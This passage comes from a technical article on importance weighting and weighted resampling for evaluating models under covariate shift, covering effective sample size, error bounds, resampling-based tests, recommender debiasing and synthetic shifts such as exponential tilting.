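and each factor has a second moment of $e^{1/4}\approx1.28$ over the source. The coordinates are independent, so the second moments multiply and $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]=e^{d/4}$. Maia Polo and Vicente derive the general version, $e^{d\lambda^2}$ for a shift of $\lambda$ per coordinate.

| Coordinates | $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ | Share of the sample left | Worth of 1,000 examples |
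|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 78% | 779 |
| 4 | 2.72 | 37% | 368 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 8% | 82 |
| 20 | 148 | 0.7% | 7 |

With 20 coordinates the median source example has a weight of about 0.08, and the rare examples with very large weights determine the score.

Maia Polo and Vicente also prove that adding an input to $x$ can never raise the limiting share $1/\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$. Weighting by left-handedness as well as age in the older hospital would lower it. To test how this affects training, they took ten datasets, padded most of them with columns of noise to reach 32 inputs, and created shifts severe enough to push the effective share below 1%. Decision trees trained with the true weights on all inputs often did much worse than trees trained with estimated weights on a few selected inputs. The comparison favours selection somewhat, because they kept only the 75 of 7,200 simulated shifts that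 had harmed the trees most.

A tester can't drop inputs freely, however. Without frailty, for instance, the weighted score may be precise but wrong.

### When the target is more spread out than the source

Differences in spread can do more damage than differences in the mean. For one-dimensional normal distributions with means $\mu_S,\mu_T$ and variances $\sigma_S^2,\sigma_T^2$,

$$\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]=\int\frac{p_T(x)^2}{p_S(x)}\,dx=\frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_T\sqrt{2\sigma_S^2-\sigma_T^2}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_T-\mu_S)^2}{2\sigma_S^2-\sigma_T^2}\right),$$

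as long as $\sigma_T^2<2\sigma_S^2$. In the tails, $p_T^2$ falls like $e^{-x^2/\sigma_T^2}$ while $1/p_S$ grows like $e^{x^2/(2\sigma_S^2)}$. Once the target variance is at least twice the source variance, the growth is at least as strong as the decline and the integral is infinite.

The effective sample size falls sharply near that limit. With equal means, 87% of the sample remains when the target variance is 1.5 times the source variance, 44% at 1.9 times, 14% at 1.99 times, and none at twice. A target narrower than the source can't make the integral infinite, but it can still leave a small effective sample if its centre is far from the source's. In the toy regression problem of Sugiyama and colleagues, the target is half as wide as the source and centred two source standard deviations away, so $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ is about 14.9 and the 150 source examples have an effective sample size of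 about 10.

A weighted score's standard error becomes hard to estimate before its variance becomes infinite. According to *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018), when the target is wider than the source, the $k$-th moment of the weights exists only if $k<\sigma_T^2/(\sigma_T^2-\sigma_S^2)$. A stable estimate of the standard error generally needs the fourth moment, which is finite only if the target variance is less than 4/3 of the source variance. The problem therefore arises when the target variance is between 4/3 and 2 times the source variance.

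Even with infinite variance, the weighted score converges to the target risk, but this can take a very large number of examples. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, consider a source with standard deviation 1 and a target with standard deviation 10, both centred at zero, so the source covers the middle of the target. A sample of 1,000 source examples will usually contain no example further than about 3.7 source standard deviations from the centre, and 71% of target inputs lie beyond that distance. An example at that distance has a weight of about 93, while one at the centre has a weight of 0.1, so a few examples determine the score.

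### Guarantees for a given sample size

Cortes and colleagues give bounds on the error of the plain weighted score for losses between 0 and 1. If no weight exceeds $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\big|R_T-\hat R_T\big|\le M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This treats every example as if it might have the largest weight. Their sharper bound uses the second moment as well:

$$R_T\le\hat R_T+\frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

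The second bound divides $M$ by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, so a large but rare weight soon stops mattering as $n$ grows. With 10,000 examples, a largest weight of 100, a second moment of 2.56 and 95% confidence, the first bound allows an error of 136 percentage points, which is uninformative, while the second allows about 6.

These are still worst-case figures. For the 1,000 hospital patients, the second bound gives a margin of 13 points, while the actual standard error gives a one-sided margin of about 3.6. The bound is looser because it replaces $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2\ell^2]$ with $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$, as if the model were wrong about every patient. It is useful for identifying which property of the weights matters.

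The largest weight is a poor guide to the effective sample size because it is often infinite. The blog post *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two nearly identical normal distributions, with variance 1 and means 0 and 0.05. Their density ratio grows without limit in the tail, but its second moment is only 1.0025, so weighting reduces the effective sample size by about 0.25%. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, where the source is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target has density $-\log x$. The ratio is infinite at zero, but its second moment is 2, so the effective sample size is half the actual size.

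For unbounded weights, Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that requires only a finite $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$. The margin is proportional to $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]}$ and shrinks roughly like $n^{-3/8}$, a little slower than the usual $n^{-1/2}$, but the bound holds for a whole class of models at once, which helps when choosing among many. They also show that such guarantees must depend on the second moment. If the class includes a model that is always wrong, that model's plain weighted score is the average weight, whose variance is exactly $(\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]-1)/n$.

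### The exponential of the divergence

A large variance doesn't always mean that a typical score is far off, because the variance also counts enormous weights that most samples never contain. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, asked instead how many examples a tester needs for the estimate to be close with high probability. Their answer uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the weight over the target:

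$$D=\mathbb{E}_T\big[\log w(x)\big].$$

If $\log w$ doesn't vary much across the target, a source sample of roughly $e^{D}$ is both necessary and sufficient. Typical target inputs then have weights of about $e^D$, which means they are about $e^D$ times rarer in the source than in the target, and a much smaller source sample will probably contain none of them. The plain weighted score then tends to be too low, because the examples that should carry most of the weight are missing. Self-normalising doesn't change the required sample size.

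The variance of the weights can suggest that far more examples are needed than $e^D$. Chatterjee and Diaconis compare two binomial distributions, which could describe patients with 100 independent yes/no characteristics, each present with probability 50% in the source and 70% in the target. Here $e^D$ is about 3,700, give or take a factor of about 50 for the variation in $\log w$, while $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ is about 2.8 million. In general $e^D\le\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$, and *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) stresses that the gap can be arbitrarily large. If the source and target are normal with the same mean and the target has twice the variance, the second moment is infinite but $e^D$ is only 1.17. If the target's standard deviation is ten times the source's, $e^D$ is about 3 × 10²⁰, so weighting is hopeless by either measure.

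Weighting begins to work at the threshold, but a precise score may need far more data. Above the threshold, the error bound shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best possible bounds. The variance, if finite, is still more useful for computing a margin of error when the sample is well above the threshold. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives minimum sample sizes from both measures and finds them more informative than symmetric distances such as total variation.

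Measuring rare errors takes even more data. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for estimating a small probability with small relative error. Applied to a model's error rate, it requires $n$ to be much larger than $w(x)/R_T$ for the target inputs on which the model typically errs. If the model errs on 1% of target inputs, and those inputs have weights of about 50, $n$ must be well above 5,000. Such errors occur on average once per 5,000 source examples, so a smaller test could easily contain none.

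A standard error computed from the sample doesn't reliably reveal this problem. In the example with 100 characteristics, nearly every source example has a weight close to zero, so the weighted losses appear to vary little and the standard error can be small. Chatterjee and Diaconis found that the estimated standard error stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, including sizes at which the estimate was very inaccurate. They recommend checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, and suggest 1% as a possible threshold.

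They also give a case where their own check fails. The source is uniform over $N$ points. The target puts slightly more than half of its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly over the others. A sample much smaller than $N$ will almost certainly miss the special point. Every example in it then has a weight of about 0.5, so the largest share of the total weight is tiny and the effective sample size is the full $n$, even though the sample contains nothing from half of the target. A tester who knows the exact weights can still detect the problem, because they average about 0.5 when they should average 1, but self-normalising rescales the weights and removes this difference.

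### Inputs that the source never contains

More data would eventually help in that example, but no amount will help if the source can never produce some of the target's inputs, because the tester has no losses on those inputs to weight.

Suppose 10% of the target hospital's patients are over 80, the source hospital treats nobody that old, and the model errs on 15% of the target's other patients. The true risk is 0.9 × 15% plus 0.1 times the error rate on the over-80s, so it lies between 13.5% and 23.5%. The plain weighted average converges to 13.5%, as if the model never erred on the over-80s. The self-normalised average converges to 15%, as if it erred on them as often as on everyone else. Both standard errors would shrink as the sample grew, but without further assumptions the data can only narrow the true risk to the range from 13.5% to 23.5%.

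Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, survey the same difficulty across several sciences. They distinguish missing coverage from thin overlap, where the density ratio exists but can be arbitrarily large, and warn against treating missing coverage as a severe case of thin overlap. Truncating the weights may stabilize the estimate, but it can't add information about inputs nobody observed. Assuming that the average outcome changes only gradually between similar inputs can narrow the interval, by an amount that depends on how gradual the change is.

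When the examples are records of processes over time, each weight is a product of one factor per step. If the steps are independent, their second moments multiply together, as those of the coordinates do in the normal example. A second moment of only 1.1 per step becomes 117 after 50 steps. Reinforcement learning researchers encounter this when they use logs of an old decision policy to predict how well a new one would do. They call adequate coverage "concentrability", while researchers who study causal effects call it "positivity" and computational chemists call it "phase-space overlap".

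The fields have responded differently because they can collect different data. Chemists estimating the free energy difference between two molecular states often simulate a chain of intermediate states so that each overlaps with the next, and guidelines in their field call for reporting the overlap. A tester could copy this only by collecting labelled data from intermediate populations. Ecologists compare the places animals use with the places available to them. They must choose what counts as available, and that choice also determines where the ratio is defined. Climate scientists who ask how much warming changed the odds of a heat wave have no observations from a world without the warming, so they simulate one.

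## Drawing a test set by weighted resampling

Weighted resampling draws examples from the labelled source pool with probability proportional to their importance weights, instead of multiplying losses by those weights. The tester then scores the model on the drawn set as if it came from the target. The method needs the same inputs as the reweighted test loss, but it produces an ordinary dataset with no weights attached.

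### The procedures

The simplest procedure samples with replacement. The tester divides each weight by the sum of all the weights,

$$q_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(x_j)},$$

draws one example with these probabilities, puts it back, and repeats this until the new set has $m$ examples. Some examples may appear several times and others not at all. Donald Rubin proposed the procedure in 1987 in a comment on Tanner and Wong (1987), *The Calculation of Posterior Distributions by Data Augmentation*, as a way to fill in missing data, and called it sampling/importance resampling (SIR). Smith and Gelfand (1991), in *Bayes Theorem from a Sampling-Resampling Perspective*, call it a "weighted bootstrap" and use it to turn a sample from a Bayesian prior into a sample from the posterior.

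It works for the same reason as the reweighted test loss. For any set $A$ of possible examples, the probability that a draw falls in $A$ is

$$\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbf 1[(x_i,y_i)\in A]}{\sum_i w(x_i)}\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb{E}_S\big[w(x)\,\mathbf 1[(x,y)\in A]\big]=P_T(A)$$

as $n$ grows. The quality of the approximation depends on the size of the pool. Smith and Gelfand note that the drawn set can be as large as one likes, but that the pool has to be larger the less the two distributions resemble each other.

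When sampling without replacement, the tester removes each example after drawing it and rescales the probabilities of the rest. All $m$ examples are then different, but the heavily weighted ones gradually run out. If $m=n$, the drawn set is the whole pool, so it has the source's mix.

In rejection sampling, the tester goes through the source examples once and keeps each with probability $w(x)/M$, where $M$ is the largest value the density ratio $w(x)$ can take. The inputs of the kept examples have density proportional to $p_S(x)\,w(x)/M=p_T(x)/M$, so under covariate shift the kept set is an exact sample from the target. The tester can't choose the size of this set, which averages $n/M$ for $n$ source examples. In the hospital example, where 20% of source patients and 70% of target patients are 65 or over, $M$ is 3.5. The tester keeps all 200 older patients and each younger one with probability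 0.375/3.5, or about 11%. That leaves about 286 of the 1,000 patients, 70% of them older.

Because $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ can't exceed $M$, rejection never keeps more examples, on average, than the effective sample size that a large pool tends to (390 here). It can keep far fewer. In the toy regression problem of Sugiyama and colleagues the density ratio peaks at about 29, so rejection would keep about 5 of the 150 examples. Where the ratio has no maximum, as with two nearly identical normal distributions, exact rejection is impossible even if weighting costs almost nothing. A tester can pick a smaller $M$ and always keep examples whose weight exceeds it, but those examples will then be too rare in the result. (Experimenters use the same keep-or-discard step, with a rule of their own, to create artificial shifts.)

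### Duplicates and the size of the drawn set

Any two draws with replacement pick the same example with probability $\sum_i q_i^2$, which is one divided by the effective sample size. A set of $m$ draws contains $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of repeated pairs is

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2\,n_{\mathrm{eff}}}.$$

For 100 draws from the hospital pool this is 4,950/390, or about 13. The number grows with the square of $m$, so duplicates are rare in small sets and soon become common in larger ones. Sampling without replacement avoids them but gets the mix wrong:

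| Patients drawn | Repeated pairs, with replacement | Share 65 or over, with replacement | Share 65 or over, without replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.3 | 70% | 69% |
| 100 | 13 | 70% | 66% |
| 300 | 115 | 70% | 55% |

Duplicates do not bias an average score, but software that treats the drawn examples as independent will understate the standard error. A set of 1,000 draws with replacement contains only about 444 different patients. Treating the draws as 1,000 separate target patients would give a standard error of 1.1 percentage points for the model's error rate, when the true figure is about 2.3.

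### When to resample and when to weight

For an average loss, direct weighting is better than resampling because it uses every example in the pool, whereas a resampled score also depends on which examples the tester drew. In the hospital example, the self-normalised weighted score has a standard error of 2.0 points. Scoring the model on 1,000 draws with replacement raises this to 2.3, and on 100 draws to 4.1. Rejection sampling does nearly as well as weighting here, at 2.1 points from its 286 patients, while 286 draws with replacement give 2.9. Averaging the score over many resamples would remove the added noise, but the result would only approach the self-normalised weighted score.

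Resampling is more useful for scores that aren't averages over single examples. The AUC, for instance, compares pairs of one positive and one negative case, so there is no single loss per example to multiply by a weight. A tester can still weight each pair by the product of its two examples' weights. But for a more complicated score or a significance test, somebody would have to work out a weighted version first, and many existing programs don't accept weights. Drawing a small test set also saves money when each example is expensive to score, such as when a person has to grade the model's answer.

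### Significance tests on a resample

Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts*, asked when a significance test remains valid on resampled data. They start from a test that would work on a sample from the target, resample $m$ examples from the source, and run the test unchanged on those. The properties that matter are the false positive rate, which is how often the test rejects a true hypothesis (usually set at 5%), and the power, which is how often it rejects a false one.

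Their resampling scheme, which they call "distinct replacement", draws a sequence of examples $i_1,\dots,i_m$ with probability

$$P(i_1,\dots,i_m)\propto\begin{cases}\prod_{\ell=1}^m w(x_{i_\ell}) & \text{if all } m \text{ examples are different,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

(Their introduction shows the ratio inverted, as source over target, but the method's weights are target over source.) One way to follow this rule is to sample with replacement and start the whole sample over whenever an example repeats. Sampling without replacement also yields distinct examples, but it gives the possible sets somewhat different probabilities than the rule does, because it rescales the weights after each draw.

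Starting again is practical only for small sets. In the hospital example, 32 draws contain no repeat about 28% of the time, but 100 draws contain none only a few times in a million. For larger sets, Thams and colleagues draw without replacement, then accept or reject the whole set with a probability that corrects for the difference between the two methods. If that also takes too long, they skip the accept-or-reject step, which they report gives similar results in many cases.

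The paper's main theorem assumes that the resample size $m$ grows without limit while $m/\sqrt n$ tends to zero, and that the second moment $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ is finite. The probability that the test rejects on the resample then tends to the same limit as on a real target sample. A test with a 5% false positive rate in large target samples therefore has the same rate in large resamples, and if its power approaches 100% on target data, its power on the resample does too.

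Drawing $m$ points with replacement from a large pool of $n$ gives about $m^2\,\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]/(2n)$ repeated pairs on average. This number tends to zero if $m$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$ and the second moment of the weights is finite. The draw then almost never contains a duplicate, so requiring distinct points hardly changes it. Thams and colleagues extend the theorem to sampling with replacement under a stricter condition on the weights, which any bounded density ratio satisfies.

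The drawback is that the test uses few examples. With a pool of 10,000, $\sqrt n$ is 100, so the test has roughly the power of one on 100 target examples. The theorem is also asymptotic, so it doesn't specify how large the pool must be, and convergence can be slower for some distributions than for others. A stronger version of the theorem guarantees uniform convergence, but it needs one bound on the second moment that covers every distribution the hypothesis allows.

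When the tester has to estimate the weights, Thams and colleagues split the data, using one part to estimate the density ratio and the other to draw the resample. The estimate $\hat w$ must be accurate enough that $(\hat w(x)/w(x))^{n^a}$ stays close to 1 for some exponent $a$ between 0 and 1, and $m$ must grow more slowly than both $n^a$ and $\sqrt n$. The condition raises the ratio to a power because the probability of a drawn set is a product of $m$ weights, so small errors can compound. If 100 weights are each 1% too high relative to the others, their product is about 2.7 times its correct value.

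The split assigns $n_1$ examples to estimating the weights and $n_2$ to drawing the resample, where $n_1^a=\sqrt{n_2}$. For $a=0.4$ and 10,000 examples, about 8,600 go to estimation and 1,400 remain to draw from, so the resample can contain a few dozen examples at most. Thams and colleagues treat the split as a device for the proof, and in practice they use all of the data for both steps.

### Choosing the size by experiment

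A limit of $\sqrt n$ is often too strict. If the target and source were identical, for example, the tester could use the whole pool. Thams and colleagues therefore tried to find the largest size that still works for a given dataset. Their procedure applies when the tester knows the form of the distribution that the shift changed:

1. Start with a small $m$ and draw several resamples of that size.
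2. Run a goodness-of-fit test on each, comparing the resampled inputs with the distribution they should follow.
3. If the average p-value is no lower than chance would explain, increase $m$ and repeat. Otherwise go back to the previous size.

They checked this on 10,000 simulated observations of three variables, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. The weights removed the dependence between $X$ and $Z$, so any remaining correlation between $X$ and $Y$ had to come from a direct effect. When there was no direct effect, the test gave about 5% false positives for resample sizes $m$ up to $\sqrt n=100$ and moderately beyond, but the rate moved away from 5% as $m$ grew further. The sizes their procedure chose gave more power than $m=100$ and kept the false positive rate near 5%.

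They then kept $m$ at 100 and made the target wider. In this setup the second moment of the weights is finite only if the target's standard deviation is below $\sqrt6$ (about 2.45). Power fell as the standard deviation approached that value, and the false positive rate eventually moved away from 5% after the standard deviation passed it.

Another simulation had a single yes/no variable that was "yes" in 10% of the source and 90% of the target. It tested the true hypothesis that more than 80% of the target was "yes", with $m=n^a$ for various exponents $a$. The false positive rate was correct at every pool size for exponents below 0.5, and somewhat larger exponents seemed to work too. Much larger ones fail because a pool of 1,000 has only about 100 "yes" examples, so any set of more than 125 different examples must be less than 80% "yes".

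Thams and colleagues also compared resampling with direct weighting for testing whether an outcome's mean is zero, using 100 observations. As they moved the target step by step away from the source, the true mean also moved away from zero, so the difference would have become easier to detect with real target data. The weighted test instead lost power as a few weights came to dominate. Resampling did not lose power, and neither did weighting with the ten largest weights cut to the size of the tenth largest.

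Sampling without replacement has a similar effect to capping the weights, since no example can appear twice however large its weight. This makes a test more robust but can bias an estimated score. In the hospital example, sampling without replacement gives sets with 68% older patients at $m=32$, 63% at $m=100$ and 47% at $m=300$. The expected error rate in the sets of 300 is 12.0%, compared with the true rate of 15.5%. A tester could use such a set to show that the model does worse at the target hospital, but it would understate how much worse.

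### Comparing two models under shift

Resampling is a natural way to decide which of two models will do better on the target, especially if the score is AUC. Thams and colleagues simulated 3,000 examples whose inputs formed two clusters of equal size, each with its own rule for the labels. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on 2,000 examples and kept the other 1,000 for testing. The target contained only one of the clusters. On each resample they ran DeLong's test, a standard test for the difference between two AUCs, to see whether the logistic regression was better.

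Over 500 repetitions, the test favoured the logistic regression every time on real target data, 87.4% of the time on the resamples, and never on the unweighted source data. Someone who tested only on the unweighted source data would therefore have had no reason to choose the logistic regression, even though it was the better model on the target.

The shift was easy, though. The density ratio is close to 2 throughout the cluster that the target keeps and close to 0 in the other, so weighted resampling amounts to picking examples from one cluster. About half of the source sample remains useful, and Thams and colleagues knew the ratio exactly. The simulation shows that resampling can recover a reversed ranking under good conditions, but it gives little evidence about shifts where the source and target overlap only slightly.

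### Weighted test sets for recommender systems

Recommender systems provide a rare chance to check weighted test sets against real target labels. They are usually tested on ratings that users chose to give. People tend to rate popular items and items they like, so a system can score well by recommending what is popular. The target is a set of ratings in which every user-item pair is equally likely to appear. Researchers can approximate it by asking users to rate randomly chosen items, but this is expensive, and impractical for items, such as films, that take hours to judge.

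Carraro and Bridge (2020), in *Debiased Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, used two datasets in which the same users rated both items they chose and items assigned to them at random. Webscope R3 has about 129,000 ratings of chosen songs and 54,000 of assigned songs, from 5,400 users and 1,000 songs. Coat has 6,960 ratings of chosen coats and 4,640 of assigned coats, from 290 users and 300 coats. On a scale from 1 to 5, songs averaged 2.87 when users chose them and 1.81 when they were assigned.

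Each user $u$ and item $i$ gets a weight, $w_u$ or $w_i$, equal to its share of the target ratings divided by its share of the source ratings. If users and items are treated as independent, the natural sampling probability is proportional to $w_u w_i$. Carraro and Bridge instead used $w_u w_i^2$, based on preliminary experiments and on earlier research that had found item popularity to be a particularly strong source of bias. Because the item weight is squared, the combined weights are no longer density ratios. One version of the method takes the target shares from a small sample of the random ratings. The other needs no random ratings because it assumes that all users have equal shares, as do all items. They also tested SKEW, an existing method that samples ratings in inverse proportion to an item's popularity.

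They trained five recommenders on 60% of the freely chosen ratings and used each method to draw half of the remaining 40% as a test set. The score was Recall@10, the share of the items a user liked that appear in the system's top ten. The table gives the true score for the song data, measured on random ratings, and how far each test set's score was above or below it:

| Recommender | True Recall@10 | All held-out ratings | SKEW | Weights from random ratings | Weights assuming equal shares |
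|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive ratings | 0.056 | +280% | −14% | −68% | −79% |
| Highest average rating | 0.016 | −77% | −50% | −51% | −49% |
| Similar users | 0.073 | +273% | +35% | −9% | −24% |
| Similar items | 0.071 | +313% | +45% | −2% | −17% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.077 | +258% | +90% | +66% | +52% |

The ordinary test set overstated four of the five scores by a factor of more than three. The weighted sets gave scores much closer to the true ones. An unweighted random half of the ordinary set did almost as badly as the full set, so the improvement came from the weights. Even with weighting, only the scores for the two methods based on similar users or items were close enough to use as predictions, and the score for the simple popularity method went from far too high to far too low. On the coat data, all the weighted sets still overstated the score for matrix factorisation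 by more than 100%.

A tester may care only about ranking the systems correctly. On the song data, the weighted sets raised Kendall's $\tau$, a measure of agreement between two rankings, from 0.6 to 0.8. Five systems make ten pairs, so this means one more pair was ordered correctly. The two similarity methods, whose true scores barely differ, were still in the wrong order. On the coat data, weighting lowered $\tau$ from 0.2 to 0, but with matrix factorisation left out, $\tau$ was 0.7 for the weighted sets and 0.3 for the full set. A longer follow-up, *A sampling approach to Debiasing the offline evaluation of recommender systems*, found that only one pair of systems differed significantly on the random coat ratings, so there was hardly a true ranking to recover.

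The follow-up also varied the size of the drawn set from 10% to 100% of the held-out ratings. Larger sets were more like the biased data, as larger draws without replacement from the hospital pool are more like the source. On the song data, the sets weighted by random ratings came within 15% of the truth for all five systems when the best size was used for each. But the best size ranged from 20% to 70% across systems, and finding it required random ratings, which a tester would normally lack.

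Even the weighted sets contained too many high ratings. In the follow-up, weighting reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of song ratings and random ratings only from 0.417 to about 0.35. One likely reason is that people choose what to rate partly by how much they like it, so selection depends on the label. Weights based on the user and the item can't fully correct for that.

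The random ratings are an imperfect standard too. Carraro and Bridge note that people who agree to rate random items may be unusual, and that earlier items may influence later ratings. *Debias Can be Unreliable* (2024) shows that Recall, calculated in the usual way on randomly assigned ratings, can differ from Recall on a dataset where users have rated every item, and it proposes a corrected calculation.

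## Creating shifts of known size from a single dataset

Carraro and Bridge could check their weighted test sets only because the same people had also rated randomly assigned items. Experimenters rarely have such data, but they can create a synthetic shift, as Zadrozny did with people under 30. They can then check any prediction about the new target against its labels.

Suppose the experimenter's sampling rule keeps an example with probability $a(x)$. The kept examples have the distribution

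$$p_T(x,y)=\frac{a(x)\,p_S(x)}{\mathbb{E}_S[a(x)]}\;p_S(y\mid x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x)=\frac{a(x)}{\mathbb{E}_S[a(x)]}.$$

The factor $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same because $a$ doesn't depend on the label. Jiao and colleagues add that the inputs need a positive chance of selection in both samples. Re-encoding the inputs afterwards doesn't change the label's conditional distribution, as long as different inputs get different codes.

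### The 2007 rule

In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* (2007), Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues used such a rule to compare ways of estimating the density ratio. They took nine standard datasets and scaled every input to lie between 0 and 1. In each trial they picked one input coordinate $c$ at random, then drew examples from the pool one at a time and accepted each into the test set with probability $\min(1, 4x_c^2)$, until they had 500. They drew 100 training examples uniformly from the rest. The training set is the source and the test set is the target. They gave the methods the test inputs but used the test labels only to measure the final error.

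The size of the resulting shift depends on how $x_c$ is distributed. If it is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rule accepts two thirds of the examples on average, so the weight is 1.5 times the acceptance probability:

| $x_c$ | Chance of acceptance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 36% | 0.54 |
| 0.4 | 64% | 0.96 |
| 0.5 or more | 100% | 1.5 |

Half of the training inputs and a quarter of the test inputs then have $x_c$ below 0.5. This shift is mild, with $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ equal to 1.35, so the effective sample size after weighting is 74% of the original. If a few outliers stretched the scale so that nearly all values lay evenly between 0 and 0.5, that figure would be about 56%. If every value lay above 0.5, there would be no shift. If $x_c$ were a yes/no answer coded as 1 and 0, the test set would contain only "yes" answers. The reported errors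 are averages over 100 trials, each with a newly drawn $c$, so they mix shifts of different sizes.

Sugiyama and colleagues discarded the rejected examples instead of returning them to the pool. Returning them would have left too many examples with small $x_c$ in the pool. The training set would then have shifted too, in the opposite direction, and the density ratio would no longer have been proportional to $\min(1,4x_c^2)$.

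### Exponential tilting

A more adjustable rule, called exponential tilting, gives each example a weight proportional to $\exp(\beta^\top x)$, where $\beta$ has one entry per input. A positive entry makes large values of that input more common, a negative entry makes them rarer, and $\beta=0$ leaves the data unchanged. Tilting by $\beta$ and then by $\beta'$ is the same as tilting once by $\beta+\beta'$, so an experimenter can strengthen a shift in small steps without changing its direction. A tilt moves the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 by $\beta$ and leaves the variance unchanged. For a yes/no input, it multiplies the odds of "yes" by $e^\beta$.

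The best-known example is in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019), which uses 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, each with five inputs. The paper studies split conformal prediction. To build prediction intervals, this method fits a model on one part of the data, finds the size that 90% of the model's errors on a second part stay within, and puts a margin of that size on either side of each new prediction. If the new data come from the same distribution, about 90% of the intervals contain the true value.

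Tibshirani and colleagues used a quarter of the data to fit a linear regression, a quarter to measure its errors, and half for testing. They drew a shifted test set from the test half by sampling with replacement, with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta^\top x)$ and $\beta=(-1,0,0,0,1)$. This favours low values of the first input, log frequency, and high values of the fifth, a measure of the air layer along the wing. Over 5,000 random splits, the prediction intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time on the ordinary test data and 82.2% of the time on the shifted data. Replacing the ordinary percentile of the measured errors with one weighted by $\exp(\beta^\top x)$ brought coverage on the shifted data back to 90.8%. Coverage varied more from split to split than without a shift, because the weighted errors had a smaller effective sample size.

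Other researchers have reused the same data with different tilts. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) uses $\beta=(2,0,0,0,-3)$, a longer vector in roughly the opposite direction. Results under one tilt are a poor guide to results under the other, because a model can be accurate at one end of an input's range and inaccurate at the other.

### From one tilt to a curve

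To measure how performance changes with shift strength, the experimenter applies a series of tilts, draws a labelled target set at each strength, and scores the model on it. To test a method for predicting performance, the experimenter also computes the method's estimate at each strength, using labels only from the source data, and checks how strong the shift can get before the estimate differs much from the measured score.

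The hospital example shows what such a curve looks like. The model errs on 5% of patients under 65 and 20% of older ones, who make up 20% of the source. Tilting on age group gives:

| $\beta$ | Share 65 and over | Model's error | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Worth of 1,000 source patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8.0% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 40% | 11.1% | 0.11 | 793 |
| 2 | 65% | 14.7% | 0.47 | 443 |
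| 3 | 83% | 17.5% | 0.93 | 285 |
| 4 | 93% | 19.0% | 1.27 | 230 |

The error levels off below 20% because the target can't contain more than 100% older patients.

The last two columns give alternatives to $\beta$ for measuring the strength of a shift. An alternative is needed because $\beta$ depends on the units of $x$, so a tilt of 1 can be negligible for one input and very large for another. *JAWS* (2022) sets the tilt separately for each dataset so that the effective sample size falls by a similar amount in each. For data with many inputs, it tilts on a summary made by principal component analysis, which compresses many inputs into a few. Other researchers use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. These measures can give conflicting results. For example, two narrow distributions side by side that don't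 overlap are close in Wasserstein distance, but no weighting can turn one into the other.

No measure of a shift's strength predicts by itself how much accuracy will fall, because that depends on where the model errs. In *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026), changing the mix of classes in the training data by a divergence of up to 0.29 altered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on average. In the hospital table, a divergence of 0.11 raises the error by 3 points.

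Because the weights are known, these curves can also help separate failures caused by errors in estimating the weights from failures caused by the weights being very unequal. *TILT* (2026) compares training methods on simulated shifts of increasing strength, using the exact density ratio to rule out estimation error. At zero shift, weighted and ordinary training gave essentially the same results. As the shift grew, weighted training deteriorated rapidly because the exact weights became increasingly unequal.

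### SHIFT15M

*SHIFT15M* (Kimura, Nakamura and Saito, 2021) is a benchmark built around graded shifts. It contains image features of about 15 million clothing items from 2.6 million outfits that users posted on the Japanese fashion site IQON between 2010 and 2020. A researcher specifies the type and size of the shift, and the benchmark's software returns training and test sets that differ by that shift.

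In one task, a linear regression predicts how many likes an outfit received from the user's ID and the items' prices. These are errors at different Wasserstein distances between training and test data:

| Distance | Ordinary training | Fully weighted | Relative weights ($\alpha=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 25.7 | 9.7 |
| 20 | 17.1 | 32.6 | 9.6 |
| 30 | 28.8 | 26.8 | 9.7 |
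| 40 | 39.6 | 20.2 | 12.4 |
| 50 | 48.8 | 14.5 | 14.7 |

Relative weights replace $p_S$ in the denominator of the ratio with $(1-\alpha)p_S+\alpha p_T$, which keeps every weight at or below $1/\alpha$. Full weighting cut the error by 70% at distance 50 but more than doubled it at distance 10, so an experiment at distance 50 alone would have shown only the improvement.

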